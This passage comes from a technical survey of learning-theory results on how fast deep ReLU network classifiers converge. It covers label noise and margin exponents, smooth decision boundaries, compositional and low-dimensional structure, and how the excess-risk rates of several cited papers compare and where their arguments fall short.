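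Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a common one and a rare one with probability p, and each input's label never varies. A sample of size n misses the rare input with probability (1 - p)^n. The classifier must then guess its label, so the expected excess risk is about p(1 - p)^n/2 if both labels are equally plausible. For p = 0.001, this is about 0.0002 at n = 1,000 and about 0.00000002 at n = 10,000. For any fixed p, the expected excess risk falls exponentially as n grows. But a proof of a lower bound can use a different p for each n, and p = 1/n gives an expected excess risk of about 0.18/n. Replacing each input with its own region gives the same result for a distribution with a bounded density.

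Both results are therefore correct. The super-fast rate holds for one fixed distribution, with constants that depend on it, while the lower bound holds for the worst distribution at each n. Reversing the network's output at the rare input raises the expected square loss by only 4p. This limits K·t^r, so the exponential factor in the super-fast bound is at least exp(-np²/18). At p = 1/n this is almost 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for the distributions that force an error of order 1/n.

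Tepakbong and colleagues call their hard-margin rates "essentially minimax optimal", which is too strong. A small network with moderate weights fits the two-input example exactly, so the example satisfies their assumptions for every p. The worst case over their class therefore cannot fall faster than order 1/n.

They also prove an exponential rate, exp(-cn), for the case where a network of fixed size represents 2η - 1 exactly, but the constant c can be extremely small. For a network with three layers of weights, 64 units per layer, weights of at most 1, τ = 0.5, r = 2 and K = 1, the paper's own limit on how strongly the weights affect the output gives a c of about 4·10^(-37), so the guarantee is useless at any realistic sample size.

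Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on two toy datasets with two input variables. The test error fell roughly as n^(-0.77) when some inputs were ambiguous and as n^(-1.62) when there was a gap. One would expect the steeper slope for a fixed distribution with a hard margin. But this is only one toy problem, and a slope fitted over a limited range of n cannot show whether the error falls as a power of n or exponentially.

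### Ambiguous labels and scarce inputs

The noise exponent describes labels, whereas the margin exponent γ describes where the inputs lie. Kim and colleagues require, for small distances ε,

P(distance from X to the decision boundary ≤ ε) ≤ C·ε^γ, with γ at least 1.

They define the boundary as the set where η = 1/2. If η jumps across 1/2, that set is empty, and the condition makes sense only if the boundary is instead the place where the Bayes classifier switches classes. A few cases with one input variable x and a boundary at x = 1/2 show how the two exponents differ.

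| η near the boundary | Inputs near the boundary | q | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 | evenly spread | ∞ | 1 |
| η(x) = x | evenly spread | 1 | 1 |
| η(x) = 1/2 + 4(x - 1/2)³ | evenly spread | 1/3 | 1 |
| η(x) = x | density proportional to the distance from 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 | none within a fixed distance | ∞ | ∞ |

If |2η - 1| grows like the k-th power of the distance from the boundary, then q = γ/k. Scarcer inputs near the boundary therefore raise both γ and q, while a smaller k, which means that η crosses 1/2 more steeply, raises only q.

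Kim and colleagues combine the two in a theorem about smooth boundaries. With β now the smoothness of the boundary instead of η, a suitably sized ReLU network trained with the hinge loss has expected excess risk of at most a constant times

(log³n / n)^(β(q+1)/(β(q+2) + (d-1)(q+1)/γ)).

For d = 10 and β = 2, the exponents are as follows.

| γ | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
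| 3 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

In the first row, clearer labels barely help. The network still has to locate a nine-dimensional surface among evenly spread inputs, and any small error in locating the surface misclassifies some of them. If inputs are scarce near the surface, these errors matter less. When γ is infinite, neither the dimension nor the smoothness of the boundary affects the exponent. These are upper bounds, and Kim and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound for this theorem.

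### Do images satisfy these conditions?

Kim and colleagues suggest that image classification has a large margin exponent. They trained a convolutional network on the cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10, then blended five randomly chosen cat and dog pairs pixel by pixel. Blends that were between 30% and 70% dog looked unrealistic, which suggested to them that few real images lie near the boundary.

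This is weak evidence. A blend of two different cats would also look like a double exposure, even though there may be no class boundary between them. A straight line between two photographs is only one path, and the nearest point of the boundary may lie in another direction, much closer to a real image. Most importantly, γ describes how quickly the share of inputs within a distance ε of the boundary shrinks as ε decreases, and five blended pairs don't measure that. A direct test would estimate the distance from many real images to the boundary and plot the share within ε against ε, although the true boundary is unknown.

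Their second piece of evidence concerns the labels. They trained a network with the logistic loss and plotted its estimated class probabilities for the cat and dog test images. Most of these probabilities were very close to 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues cite this discussion when they argue that even an infinite q is reasonable in practice.

These probabilities are the network's estimates and may be far from η. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by making its outputs more extreme, whatever the true probabilities are. In the same paper, networks trained with the logistic loss on 5,000 images per class misclassified about 12% of the cat and dog test images. If their probabilities were accurate, at least about 24% of the images would need probabilities well away from 0 and 1, because each image adds at most half an expected error, which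 happens at a probability of 1/2. A smaller share in the middle of the histogram would mean that the network was overconfident.

Even an accurate histogram could not establish that q is infinite, because q depends on inputs whose class probability is arbitrarily close to 1/2, and any finite dataset has few or no such inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe image problems as having "only a small fraction" of inputs near 1/2, but an infinite q requires that there be none. A single q also describes the whole boundary, although the noise can vary along it.

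The value of q may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Suppose 99.9% of inputs have η equal to 0.01 or 0.99, and the remaining 0.1% have η spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Then q is at most 1, but choosing the less likely label for every ambiguous input would add only 0.0001 to the excess risk. Until the excess risk falls close to 0.0001, a classifier learns almost as if no input were ambiguous, and a network of fixed size may be enough.

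## What if only the boundary between the classes is smooth?

Most of the rates so far assume that η is smooth, but in some problems it is not. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, give the example of predicting whether a material under a known stress will break. A slightly larger force can break a stable material, so η jumps and the theorems about smooth η do not apply. The surface separating the two outcomes may still be smooth.

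The standard description of such a surface singles out one input variable, x_d, and treats the boundary as a height above the other variables. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 where

x_d ≤ g(x_1, …, x_(d-1)),

and g has smoothness β. With two inputs, g is a curve across the unit square, and inputs below the curve get the label +1. The other assumptions are that the inputs have a bounded density and that the noise condition holds with exponent q. Away from the boundary, η can be as irregular as it likes.

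For this setting, Mammen and Tsybakov gave the minimax rate in 1999 as

n^(-β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+(d-1)q)).

Kim and colleagues prove a slower rate for networks trained with the hinge loss, equal to their rate from the previous section with γ = 1:

(log³n / n)^(β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+(d-1)(q+1))).

The denominators differ by d - 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the difference is substantial when d = 5, β = 2 and q = 1.

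| | Exponent | Excess risk at n = 10^6 | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammen and Tsybakov | 0.40 | 0.004 | 5.7 times as much |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.019 | 11.3 times as much |

Including the factor log³n raises the second error from 0.019 to 0.18. Kim and colleagues left open whether the hinge loss caused the slower rate. Later work traced the slower rate to how η behaves along the boundary.

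### Clearer labels can slow the worst case

A rough calculation explains the faster rate. Suppose the inputs are evenly spread and |2η - 1| grows like t^(1/q) at distance t from the boundary. A classifier that misplaces the boundary by h gets about a fraction h of the inputs wrong. Each of those inputs has an excess probability of error of up to h^(1/q), so the classifier's excess risk is about h^(1+1/q).

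How small can a method make h? A boundary of smoothness β can have bumps of height h that are about h^(1/β) wide in each of the other d - 1 directions. About n·h^(1+(d-1)/β) training examples fall inside each bump, and detecting a bias of h^(1/q) takes about h^(-2/q) labels. The two numbers are equal when

h = n^(-1/(1 + 2/q + (d-1)/β)),

and raising this to the power 1 + 1/q gives Mammen and Tsybakov's rate.

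For d = 5, β = 2 and a million examples, the formula gives h = 0.063 when q = 1 and h = 0.01 when q is infinite. With clearer labels, the classifier locates the boundary about six times as precisely. But each mistake now adds a constant amount to the excess risk, so the excess risk is 0.01, compared with 0.063² ≈ 0.004 when q = 1. The exponent of the convergence rate falls from 0.40 to 0.33. In general, it rises with q only if β is greater than d - 1, which is demanding when the input has many dimensions.

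The minimax exponent is not 0.40 under the noise condition alone. The condition limits how many inputs are ambiguous, so a distribution with no ambiguous inputs satisfies it for every q. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2021) studied this case, in which the input fully determines the label, in *Optimal learning of high-dimensional classification problems using deep neural networks*. Their general lower bound, applied to a boundary of smoothness β, shows that no method can achieve an error below order n^(-β/(β+d-1)), up to logarithms. For d = 5 and β = 2, the exponent is 0.33. With q = 1 and no further assumption, the best possible exponent is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33, and a guarantee of 0.40 requires a condition that excludes such clear labels.

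Removing the noise also helps classification less than it helps regression. For a regression function with ten bounded derivatives and five inputs, Petersen and Voigtlaender quote rates of n^(-0.4) with noise and n^(-2) without it. For a boundary with β = 10 and d = 5, the noise-free rate is only n^(-0.71). Even without noise, a label indicates only which side of the boundary an input is on, and the rate is slower than n^(-1) for every finite β.

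The lower bound depends on the set of possible boundaries only through its covering number. If the logarithm of the covering number at distance ε grows like ε^(-1/α), the best rate is n^(-α/(α+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The result also applies to boundaries given by Barron functions, whose Fourier transform has a bounded first moment and which vary mainly along a few directions. For these boundaries, the best rate is about n^(-1/3) when d is large, and networks that minimize the hinge loss come close to it.

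The regularity must apply to the height g. Suppose we instead required the boundary to be the zero set of some Barron function f. For any finite set of inputs with any labels, some smooth f has the right sign at every input. Multiplying f by a small positive constant makes its Fourier moment as small as we like without moving the boundary. The requirement would therefore exclude no labeling of those inputs, and the class would be impossible to learn.

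Further work adds a condition on the margin exponent γ. *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025) notes that earlier network results under this condition gave only upper bounds, and that the noise-free lower bounds did not assume it. It finds that its own learning rate is asymptotically optimal for Lipschitz boundaries (β = 1).

### How a network draws the boundary

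A ReLU network has a continuous output, so it cannot be close everywhere to a classifier that jumps at the boundary, but it can confine its errors to a thin layer around the boundary. The network first approximates g to within about ξ, then subtracts the result from x_d and passes the difference through a steep ramp. Its output is correct except within about ξ of the boundary.

Only g needs a grid, and g has d - 1 variables, so the number of nonzero weights is of order ξ^(-(d-1)/β), up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 5, β = 2 and ξ = 0.01, this is about 10,000, compared with 100,000 for approximating an equally smooth η to within 0.01.

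Petersen and Voigtlaender show that this count is optimal. They measure accuracy by the root-mean-square error ε and need ε^(-2(d-1)/β) nonzero weights. The two counts agree because a classifier with root-mean-square error ε misclassifies a fraction of about ε² of the inputs. Their lower bound assumes that each weight is stored in only order log(1/ε) bits, so a network with too few weights cannot store enough information to distinguish all the boundaries that differ by more than ε. The depth can stay fixed as the accuracy improves, although smoother boundaries need deeper networks.

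### Why the network's rate is slower

Kim and colleagues bound the approximation error by a multiple of ξ, the thickness of the layer. This gives every mistake in the layer full weight, as if |2η - 1| were 1. If |2η - 1| is small near the boundary, the bound is much too large. With q = 1 and ξ = 0.06, the actual error is nearer to 0.06², or about 0.004. But the noise condition also allows η to jump at the boundary, and then full weight is correct.

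Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary*, trace the gap to boundaries along which the separation between the classes varies. Labels are least informative where the classes are least separated, so estimation is hardest there. Approximation is most demanding where the classes are most separated, because a misplaced boundary there adds the most excess risk. The noise exponent q describes only the least separated parts of the boundary.

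To describe both, they define a separation exponent K(x) at each boundary point x. At a distance t from x, measured along the x_d direction, |2η - 1| grows like t^(1/K(x)). A linear crossing has K = 1, and K becomes infinite as the crossing approaches a jump. If K ranges from a to b along the boundary, a single network that makes the fewest errors on the sample has excess risk of order

n^(-β(a+1)/(β(a+2) + (d-1)b(a+1)/(b+1))), up to logarithms.

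When a and b both equal q, the formula gives Mammen and Tsybakov's rate. As b tends to infinity, b/(b+1) tends to 1 and the formula becomes the rate of Kim and colleagues. Changing the loss would not remove this approximation penalty, which suggests that the hinge loss did not cause it.

### Meyer's condition

The most direct remedy is to assume that the separation is equally strong along the whole boundary. Meyer (2022), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting*, requires that near the boundary

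|2η - 1| ≤ B·t^(1/q),

where t is again the distance along one coordinate and B is a constant. The noise condition prevents |2η - 1| from growing too slowly away from the boundary, and the new condition prevents it from growing too fast. Together they make q the correct exponent, which an inequality in one direction cannot do. Below the limit, η can still be highly discontinuous.

The limit applies only near the boundary because almost no distribution would satisfy it everywhere for finite q. Every classifier's excess risk would have to be at most a constant times (fraction of inputs misclassified)^(1+1/q), but a classifier can also make mistakes far from the boundary, where each one adds more excess risk. The proof requires the bound only for mistakes in a thin layer around the boundary.

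Meyer's networks have depth of order log n and, up to logarithmic factors, n^((d-1)q/(β(q+2)+(d-1)q)) nonzero weights, or n^0.4 in the running example. Every weight is a multiple of 2^(-c) between -1 and 1, where c also grows like log n. The class is finite, so the proof can count its members instead of using a covering number. The classifier predicts +1 wherever the network's output is exactly 1, and training selects the network with the fewest errors on the sample.

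This classifier reaches Mammen and Tsybakov's exponent, and a matching lower bound shows that the extra condition does not allow a faster rate. The result extends beyond a single height function to +1 regions made of several pieces in separate boxes, each with a boundary that is smooth along its own coordinate.

At realistic sample sizes, the logarithmic factors cancel the gain. For d = 5, β = 2 and q = 1, Meyer's bound is n^(-0.4)·log²n, which is 0.76 at a million examples, too large to guarantee anything. With all constants set to 1, it stays above the bound of Kim and colleagues until n is about 3·10^15. Meyer describes the result as theoretical because it relies on minimising the number of errors and on knowing q and β.

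### Local networks on a grid

Hu and colleagues consider a single exponent for the whole boundary too restrictive. They let the exponent, K, vary continuously along the boundary, so it is nearly constant over any short stretch. They divide the range of each of the first d - 1 variables into M intervals, which cuts the input cube into M^(d-1) columns. Each column gets its own network, whose output is the height of the boundary in that column.

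The local networks then have to become one network. With two inputs, take the column where x_1 lies between a and b, and let f be its local network. The joint network uses

f(u(x_1)) - f(v(x_1)) + w(x_1),

where u, v and w are piecewise linear and therefore easy to build from ReLU units. The function u leaves x_1 unchanged inside the column and replaces it with the nearer endpoint outside. In the interior, v is 0 and w is f(0), so the last two terms cancel and leave f(x_1). Outside the column, v equals u and w is 0, so the sum is zero. The joint network adds up these terms for all columns. Each local network needs about twice its original width and a few more layers.

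Only narrow strips at the edges of the columns are left over. Hu and colleagues make them 1/n² wide, so with high probability no training example falls into one. The joint network with the fewest errors overall can then also have the fewest in every column. Strips this narrow require very steep transitions, so the network's weights must grow without limit as n increases.

For d = 5, β = 2 and a smallest K of 1, the exponents are as follows.

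| Largest K | One network | Local networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The last column differs from the theorem as Hu and colleagues state it, which gives 0.40 in every row. They conclude that the rate depends only on the smallest K, because the last step of their proof treats the columns with the smallest K as the slowest to learn. That is correct if β is at least d - 1. Here β is 2 and d - 1 is 4, so the columns with the largest K are the slowest, and by the bump argument no method can learn them faster. Local networks still improve the exponent, but by less than the stated theorem implies.

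Assuming that K is continuous is also more restrictive than it appears. Hu and colleagues expect continuity to hold for regular densities such as Gaussian mixtures. But if η is infinitely differentiable and grows like a power of t at each boundary point, that power is a whole number, so K can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A continuous K cannot jump between these values, so it must be constant, and one network then already has the optimal rate. The local construction helps only when η crosses the boundary less smoothly than that.

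The number of columns is a practical obstacle. The proof sets M = log n, which is about 14 for a million examples. With five inputs, that gives about 38,000 columns, with an average of 26 examples each.

### The experiment with a cosine boundary

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with two inputs, spread evenly over the unit square. The boundary was the wave x_2 = cos(6πx_1)/4 + 1/2, which has three full periods. They set K to 1/k on the left, 1 in the middle and k on the right, with k equal to 1, 5, 10 or 100. At k = 1 the separation is the same everywhere, and the Bayes classifier misclassifies about 31% of inputs.

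The experiment compared one three-layer network of width 250 with five local networks, each with three layers of width 100. The single network had slightly more weights than the five combined. The networks were trained on 1,000 examples and tested on a million, and each run was repeated 10 times. Training minimised the cross-entropy, whereas the theorem concerns the network with the fewest errors on the training sample.

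At k = 1 the two classifiers had similar accuracy, but at larger k the local networks were clearly more accurate. In a second test with k = 10, their excess risk also fell faster as the sample size grew from 200 to 12,800.

The result at k = 1, where the separation was constant, is a useful control. Each local network covers only a short piece of the wave, which might have helped by itself, but it gave no clear benefit there. Hu and colleagues used the same random seed for the data in every repetition and varied only the initial weights and the order of the training batches, so the error bands leave out the variation between samples.

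The experiment also does not establish that the single network performs worse for the reason given in the theory, which is that it is too small to trace the boundary finely where the classes are well separated. A network of width 250 has more than 60,000 weights, which is ample for a cosine curve. The noisy labels on the left may instead have disturbed what the single network learned on the right. With separate networks, the noise would have affected only the network trained on the left. Varying the width of the single network would help distinguish these explanations.

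### Why a larger q can call for a larger network

As q increases, the recommended network shrinks if η is smooth but grows if only the boundary is smooth. For d = 5 and β = 2, the number of nonzero weights scales as follows, up to logarithmic factors.

| q | Smooth boundary, correct q everywhere | Smooth η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^0.40 | n^0.45 |
| 3 | n^0.55 | n^0.33 |
| 10 | n^0.63 | n^0.17 |
| ∞ | n^0.67 | fixed |

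A larger q lets the network approximate the class probability more crudely when η is smooth. If only the boundary is smooth, the network instead approximates the boundary's position. Each input placed on the wrong side then adds more to the excess risk as q grows, and the sample locates the boundary more precisely. The network must therefore be larger to make use of that precision.

Hu and colleagues state their requirement as width times depth, with an exponent half the one in the middle column. At constant depth this gives the same number of weights, because a dense layer has about as many weights as the square of its width. Their joint network must be large enough for the column with the largest K, and a network sized for the wrong exponent converges more slowly.

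The two columns of the table also show why knowing that the labels are clear is not enough to choose a network size. An image problem with hardly any ambiguous inputs could call for a fixed network if an empty strip separates the classes, or for one that grows like n^0.67 if the inputs continue right up to the boundary.

### Learning a boundary from pairs

Labels can be expensive, and it is sometimes easier to learn whether two inputs belong together. In *Statistical learnability of smooth boundaries via pairwise binary classification with deep ReLU networks*, Waida and Kanamori (2025) ask whether this pairwise information is enough to recover regions with smooth boundaries. In their model, the two inputs in a "similar" pair may depend on each other, while those in a "dissimilar" pair are independent. Contrastive learning, which trains networks on unlabelled data, commonly uses such pairs.

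They prove that deep ReLU networks can recover the regions with an expected squared error of order

n^(-βq/(β(q+2)+(d-1)(q+1))), up to logarithms,

where n is the number of pairs and q describes how rarely a pair is ambiguous. For d = 5, β = 2 and q = 1 the exponent is 0.14. This looks much slower than the 0.29 of Kim and colleagues, but it measures the fraction of misplaced inputs instead of the excess risk. Under the noise condition, an excess risk of r allows a misplaced fraction of order r^(q/(q+1)), which turns 0.29 into 0.14 as well. Pairs therefore give the same exponent as that theorem does for individual labels, including the extra d - 1 in the denominator.

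Labelling pairs as "similar" or "dissimilar" doesn't determine which region is which, because the labels stay the same if two regions swap names. To handle this, Waida and Kanamori use a local estimator, which searches only a restricted set of networks that may depend on the unknown distribution. Running it on real data would require extra information, though a few labelled examples from each region might be enough to identify the regions.

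## When does the rate stop depending on the number of input dimensions?

Each handwritten digit in the standard dataset MNIST is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier has 784 inputs. If we assume only that η has smoothness β = 2 and that q = 1, the best possible rate is n^(-0.005). This is still 0.93 at a million examples, and halving it takes about 3·10^59 times as much data. Yet networks trained on the 60,000 MNIST training digits misclassify fewer than 1% of new ones. Several theorems describe structure that would make such images this much easier to learn.

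### Functions built in stages

Zhang and colleagues assume that η is a composition of simple functions. The first stage computes several numbers from the input, the next stage computes several more from those, and the last stage outputs η(x). Each number is either the maximum of some numbers from the stage before or a function with smoothness β of at most d* of them. The effective dimension d* can be much smaller than d.

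For example, the first stage could combine the 784 pixels in groups of four, the second could combine the 196 results in groups of four, and so on. Stages with 196, 49, 13, 4 and 1 outputs use every pixel, but each of the 263 functions has at most four inputs, so d* = 4.

With k + 1 stages, the effective smoothness is

β_eff = β·min(1, β)^k.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitably sized ReLU network with the lowest hinge loss on the sample has expected excess risk of at most a constant times

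(log³n / n)^(β_eff(q+1)/(β_eff(q+2) + d*)).

This is the earlier formula for smooth η, with d* in place of d and β_eff in place of β. The network needs a depth of order log n, a width N of order (n/log³n)^(d*/(d*+(q+2)β_eff)) and on the order of N log n nonzero weights. The limit on weight size can be anything from 1 to a fixed power of n.

A matching lower bound shows that no method can achieve a better exponent, even if the inputs have a bounded density and η contains no maxima. Zhang and colleagues also construct a classifier that reaches the rate without the log³n factor, but it searches a specially built finite list of functions.

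For β = 2 and q = 1, the structure changes the picture completely.

| | d* = 4 | No structure, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| Rate at n = 10^6, without log³n | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| Rate at n = 10^6, with log³n | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Width at n = 10^6, without log³n | 250 | 900,000 |
| Data needed to halve the excess risk | 5.7 times as much | 3·10^59 times as much |

The improvement comes from approximating each function separately and connecting the resulting subnetworks in sequence. With β = 2, an accuracy of 0.1 requires a grid of about 100 points for a function of four variables, but about 10^392 points for a function of 784 variables.

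A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers exactly, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b - a). Finding the largest of 784 numbers takes only ten rounds of these pairwise comparisons, so the network needs few layers to do it. Maxima are useful for classifying images because a cat anywhere in the picture can determine the label.

### Why a rough late stage slows everything

An error in an early stage passes through every later one. If a later function has bounded slope, an error of ξ remains of order ξ. If its smoothness β is below 1, the error can grow to order ξ^β. The square root, for instance, has smoothness 1/2 and turns an error of 0.0001 near zero into 0.01. Each of the k later stages can enlarge the error in this way, which explains the factor min(1, β)^k. The factor never exceeds 1 because extra smoothness in later stages cannot undo an earlier error.

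With d* = 4, q = 1 and β = 1/2, the exponent falls from 0.18 for one stage to 0.11 for two and 0.015 for five. When β is at least 1, the number of stages does not affect the exponent.

Wang and Shang (2023), in *Minimax Optimal High-Dimensional Classification using Deep Neural Networks*, let each stage have its own smoothness and number of variables. A stage's effective smoothness is its β multiplied by min(1, β) for every later stage, and the slowest stage determines the rate. The order of the stages therefore matters. Suppose q = 1 and η combines functions of four variables with β = 2 and functions of one variable with β = 1/2. The exponent is 0.40 if the rough functions come first and 0.29 if they come last.

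Using a separate β for each stage can make a large difference to the exponent. If η is a sum of 784 functions, one for each pixel, each with smoothness 1/2, Wang and Shang's formula gives an exponent of 0.40, because addition is perfectly smooth. Zhang and colleagues use one β for all stages, so their formula assigns the addition a smoothness of 1/2 as well. Even the most favourable split, into three stages that each combine up to ten numbers at a time, then gives an exponent of only about 0.024. Both formulas are correct for their own classes, because the class of Zhang and colleagues also contains functions whose later stages are that rough.

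The worst case also requires the later function to be steep where η crosses 1/2, as it is in the hard examples behind the lower bound. A steep part near η = 0.9 would magnify errors too, but modest errors there do not change the predicted label.

### Other ways to remove d from the exponent

Compositional structure in η is one of several assumptions that make the exponent independent of the input dimension. The table compares it with four others, taking q = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors, and setting β = 2 in the rows that assume smoothness.

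| Assumption | Excess risk falls like | Network size |
|---|---|---|
| η built in stages with d* = 4 | n^(-0.40) | width n^0.40, depth log n |
| Boundary height is a sum of one-variable functions | n^(-0.57) | width n^0.14, depth log n |
| Bayes classifier is a small network | n^(-0.67) | width a power of log n, depth fixed or log n |
| η in a wide class containing the Barron functions | n^(-0.22) | about n^0.67 weights |
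| Inputs on a four-dimensional surface | n^(-0.40) | width n^0.40, depth log n |

The second row covers the case where only the boundary between the classes is smooth. Hu and colleagues let the height of the boundary be a composition in this setting. If the classes are equally well separated along the whole boundary, the exponent is β_eff(q+1)/(β_eff(q+2) + d*q), where β_eff and d* now describe the slowest stage of the height function. A sum of one-variable functions has d* = 1, however many terms it has.

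**A small network as the truth.** Instead of smoothness, Hu, Shang and Cheng (2020), in *Sharp Rate of Convergence for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, assume that the density of one class minus the density of the other is the output of a ReLU network, the "teacher", whose width is at most a power of log n. If the trained network, the "student", is at least as large as the teacher in every respect, the approximation error is zero. Only the estimation error remains, and it is of order (V/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)), where the class size V grows only like a power of log n.

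The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and usually crosses zero with a nonzero slope, which gives q = 1 and a rate of n^(-2/3). The noise assumption behind this holds with high probability if the teacher's weights are random. Hu, Shang and Cheng also prove a lower bound with the same exponent. If the two classes never overlap, every label is certain and the rate improves to n^(-1). A fixed depth is enough when training minimises the number of errors, while their theorem for the hinge loss allows a depth of order log n.

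The student may be smaller than the teacher, because only the pieces on which the teacher's output crosses zero affect the decision boundary. A large teacher with few such pieces is therefore still easy to copy.

The teacher-network assumption is at least as strong as the structural assumptions it replaces, because the teacher must be small. Its width is limited to log²n, which is only about 190 units at a million examples, far too few to approximate a general smooth function of 784 variables. Hu, Shang and Cheng defend the assumption on the grounds that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but that argument doesn't apply to a teacher of this size.

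**Barron functions.** A network with one hidden layer and N weights can approximate a Barron function to within order N^(-1/2) in any number of dimensions. Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, study a wider class, in which η locally has this approximation property but may be discontinuous. No method can guarantee a rate better than n^(-1/3) over their class. For networks trained with the logistic loss they prove a rate of

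n^(-(q+1)/(3(q+2))), up to logarithms,

and conclude that it is optimal apart from the logarithms. The exponent is 1/6 for q = 0 and approaches 1/3 as q grows.

The factor 1/3 in the exponent comes from balancing approximation error against estimation error. If the approximation error is N^(-1/2) and the estimation error is N/n, they are equal at N = n^(2/3), where both are n^(-1/3). The remaining factor, (q+1)/(q+2), comes from converting logistic loss into classification error.

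The rate is slow because the assumptions allow discontinuities. If a network with N weights approximates η to within N^(-1/2) at every input, the ramp construction for the hinge loss applies, and the same balancing as for smooth η gives an exponent of (q+1)/(q+4). For q = 1 the exponent is 0.40, the same as for a twice-smooth function of four variables.

**Inputs on a surface.** In the simplest case, the first four inputs determine the other 780 through smooth functions. η is then a smooth function of those four alone on every input that can occur. Zhang and colleagues require η to have the assumed form only on such inputs, so their theorem applies unchanged with d* = 4. No method can have a better exponent, because the general four-dimensional problem is a special case. Covering a closed surface such as a sphere takes several overlapping pieces of this kind, which the network has to join.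 Hu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their results for smooth boundaries extend to inputs on a surface.

Real inputs probably lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. Suppose they lie a distance ρ from it, and η has a bounded slope. A network that doesn't account for this distance estimates η with an error of order ρ, so the guarantee on its excess risk stops improving at order ρ^(q+1). With ρ = 0.1, q = 1 and constants set to 1, that limit is 0.01, which the rate n^(-0.40) reaches at 100,000 examples. To go lower, the network must learn how η varies away from the surface, where the other dimensions matter again.

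### Where the number of inputs remains

In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the exponent does not depend on d, but the constant factor in the upper bound still does. The constants in the lower bound do not depend on d.

Wang and Shang make the dependence explicit by letting d grow with n. If s is the exponent of the slowest stage, their network's excess risk is at most

C·((log³n + log²n·log d) / n)^s,

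where C is proportional to the constant in the noise condition. For s = 0.40 and n = 10^6, having 784 inputs makes the bound about 17% larger than log³n alone would, and having a million inputs makes it 32% larger. The dependence is mild because the network mainly has to discover which inputs matter. There are about 16 billion ways to choose four pixels from 784, but the estimation error depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only 23.5.

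The number of inputs, d, can therefore grow extremely fast. If log d grows like n^0.1, the exponent drops only from 0.40 to 0.36. It drops to 0.26 if the constant in the noise condition also grows like log d, which Wang and Shang allow. They require a width of at least order d, but only because they count the input layer as part of the network.

The paper's lower bound also contains log d, but the proof does not establish that factor. All the hard distributions in the proof depend on the same few inputs, so a method restricted to those inputs could perform equally well for any d. The last step of the calculation should give 1/(n log d) where the paper has (log d)/n. The true dependence on d may be weaker than the upper bound suggests.

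The number of functions in each stage has a larger effect on the rate. Wang and Shang treat this number as fixed, but in the example with 784 pixels it grows in proportion to d. The 263 functions in that example need roughly 263 times as many weights as one function, which has about the same effect as dividing the sample size by 263. This raises the rate at a million examples from 0.004 to about 0.04.

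Approximating each function can also take a large network, even with only four variables. Wang and Shang quote a version of Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem with its constants. For β = 2 and a Hölder bound of 1, the theorem requires nearly 300,000 units per layer to approximate one function of four variables to within 0.1. The grid argument, which ignores constants, gave about 100 grid points.

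The teacher-student bound depends much more strongly on the number of inputs, d, through its logarithmic factor. For training that minimises the number of errors, the power of log n in Hu, Shang and Cheng's proof grows like d². Even when both networks have one hidden layer of width log n, 784 inputs give a factor of about (log n)^614,657, and the bound stays above 1 until n has about 6.6 million digits.

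Much of this comes from a crude count of the corners of the regions that a network can form. The proof for the hinge loss counts weights instead, and d² appears there only because the assumption lets the noise constant grow with n. With a fixed noise constant and a width of log n, the bound would be about (log⁹n / n)^(2/3), which is far better but still exceeds 1 until n is about 2.5·10^13.

The network for a composite boundary has a similar problem when the separation between the classes varies, because Hu and colleagues again use a local network for every column. The width then contains a factor of log^(d-1)n, which is about 10^893 for 784 inputs and a million examples. The factor disappears when the separation is constant.

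For Barron functions, the input dimension d affects the bounds through the Fourier moment that defines the class. This moment is about √d for the Gaussian bump exp(-|x|²/2), or 28 for 784 inputs. Barron's bound on the number of units needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the moment.

### Do real data have such structure?

The lower bounds show that some property beyond smoothness is needed, but they do not identify which one. Handwritten digits may be learnable because η is a composition or because the images lie near a surface. There may also be a gap between the classes, in which case a network of fixed size achieves the rate (log n)/n. Or η may be easy to learn for a reason that none of these theorems covers.

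Zhang and colleagues consider compositions reasonable because many natural processes consist of local interactions at increasing scales. This argument is about how data arise, but η maps in the opposite direction, from the image to the label, and a simple process can produce images whose labels are hard to infer.

Wang and Shang connect the two directions by noting that η has the compositional structure when the ratio of the two class densities has it. If both classes are Gaussian, they take this to mean that the inverse covariance matrices differ in only a few entries, with a similar limit on the difference in means. Handwritten digits do not fit that description well, since a different slant or position can affect almost any pixel, but a deeper composition might still fit them. Hu and colleagues concede that the assumption "may not be the best choice for describing natural data" and present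 their result as a proof of concept.

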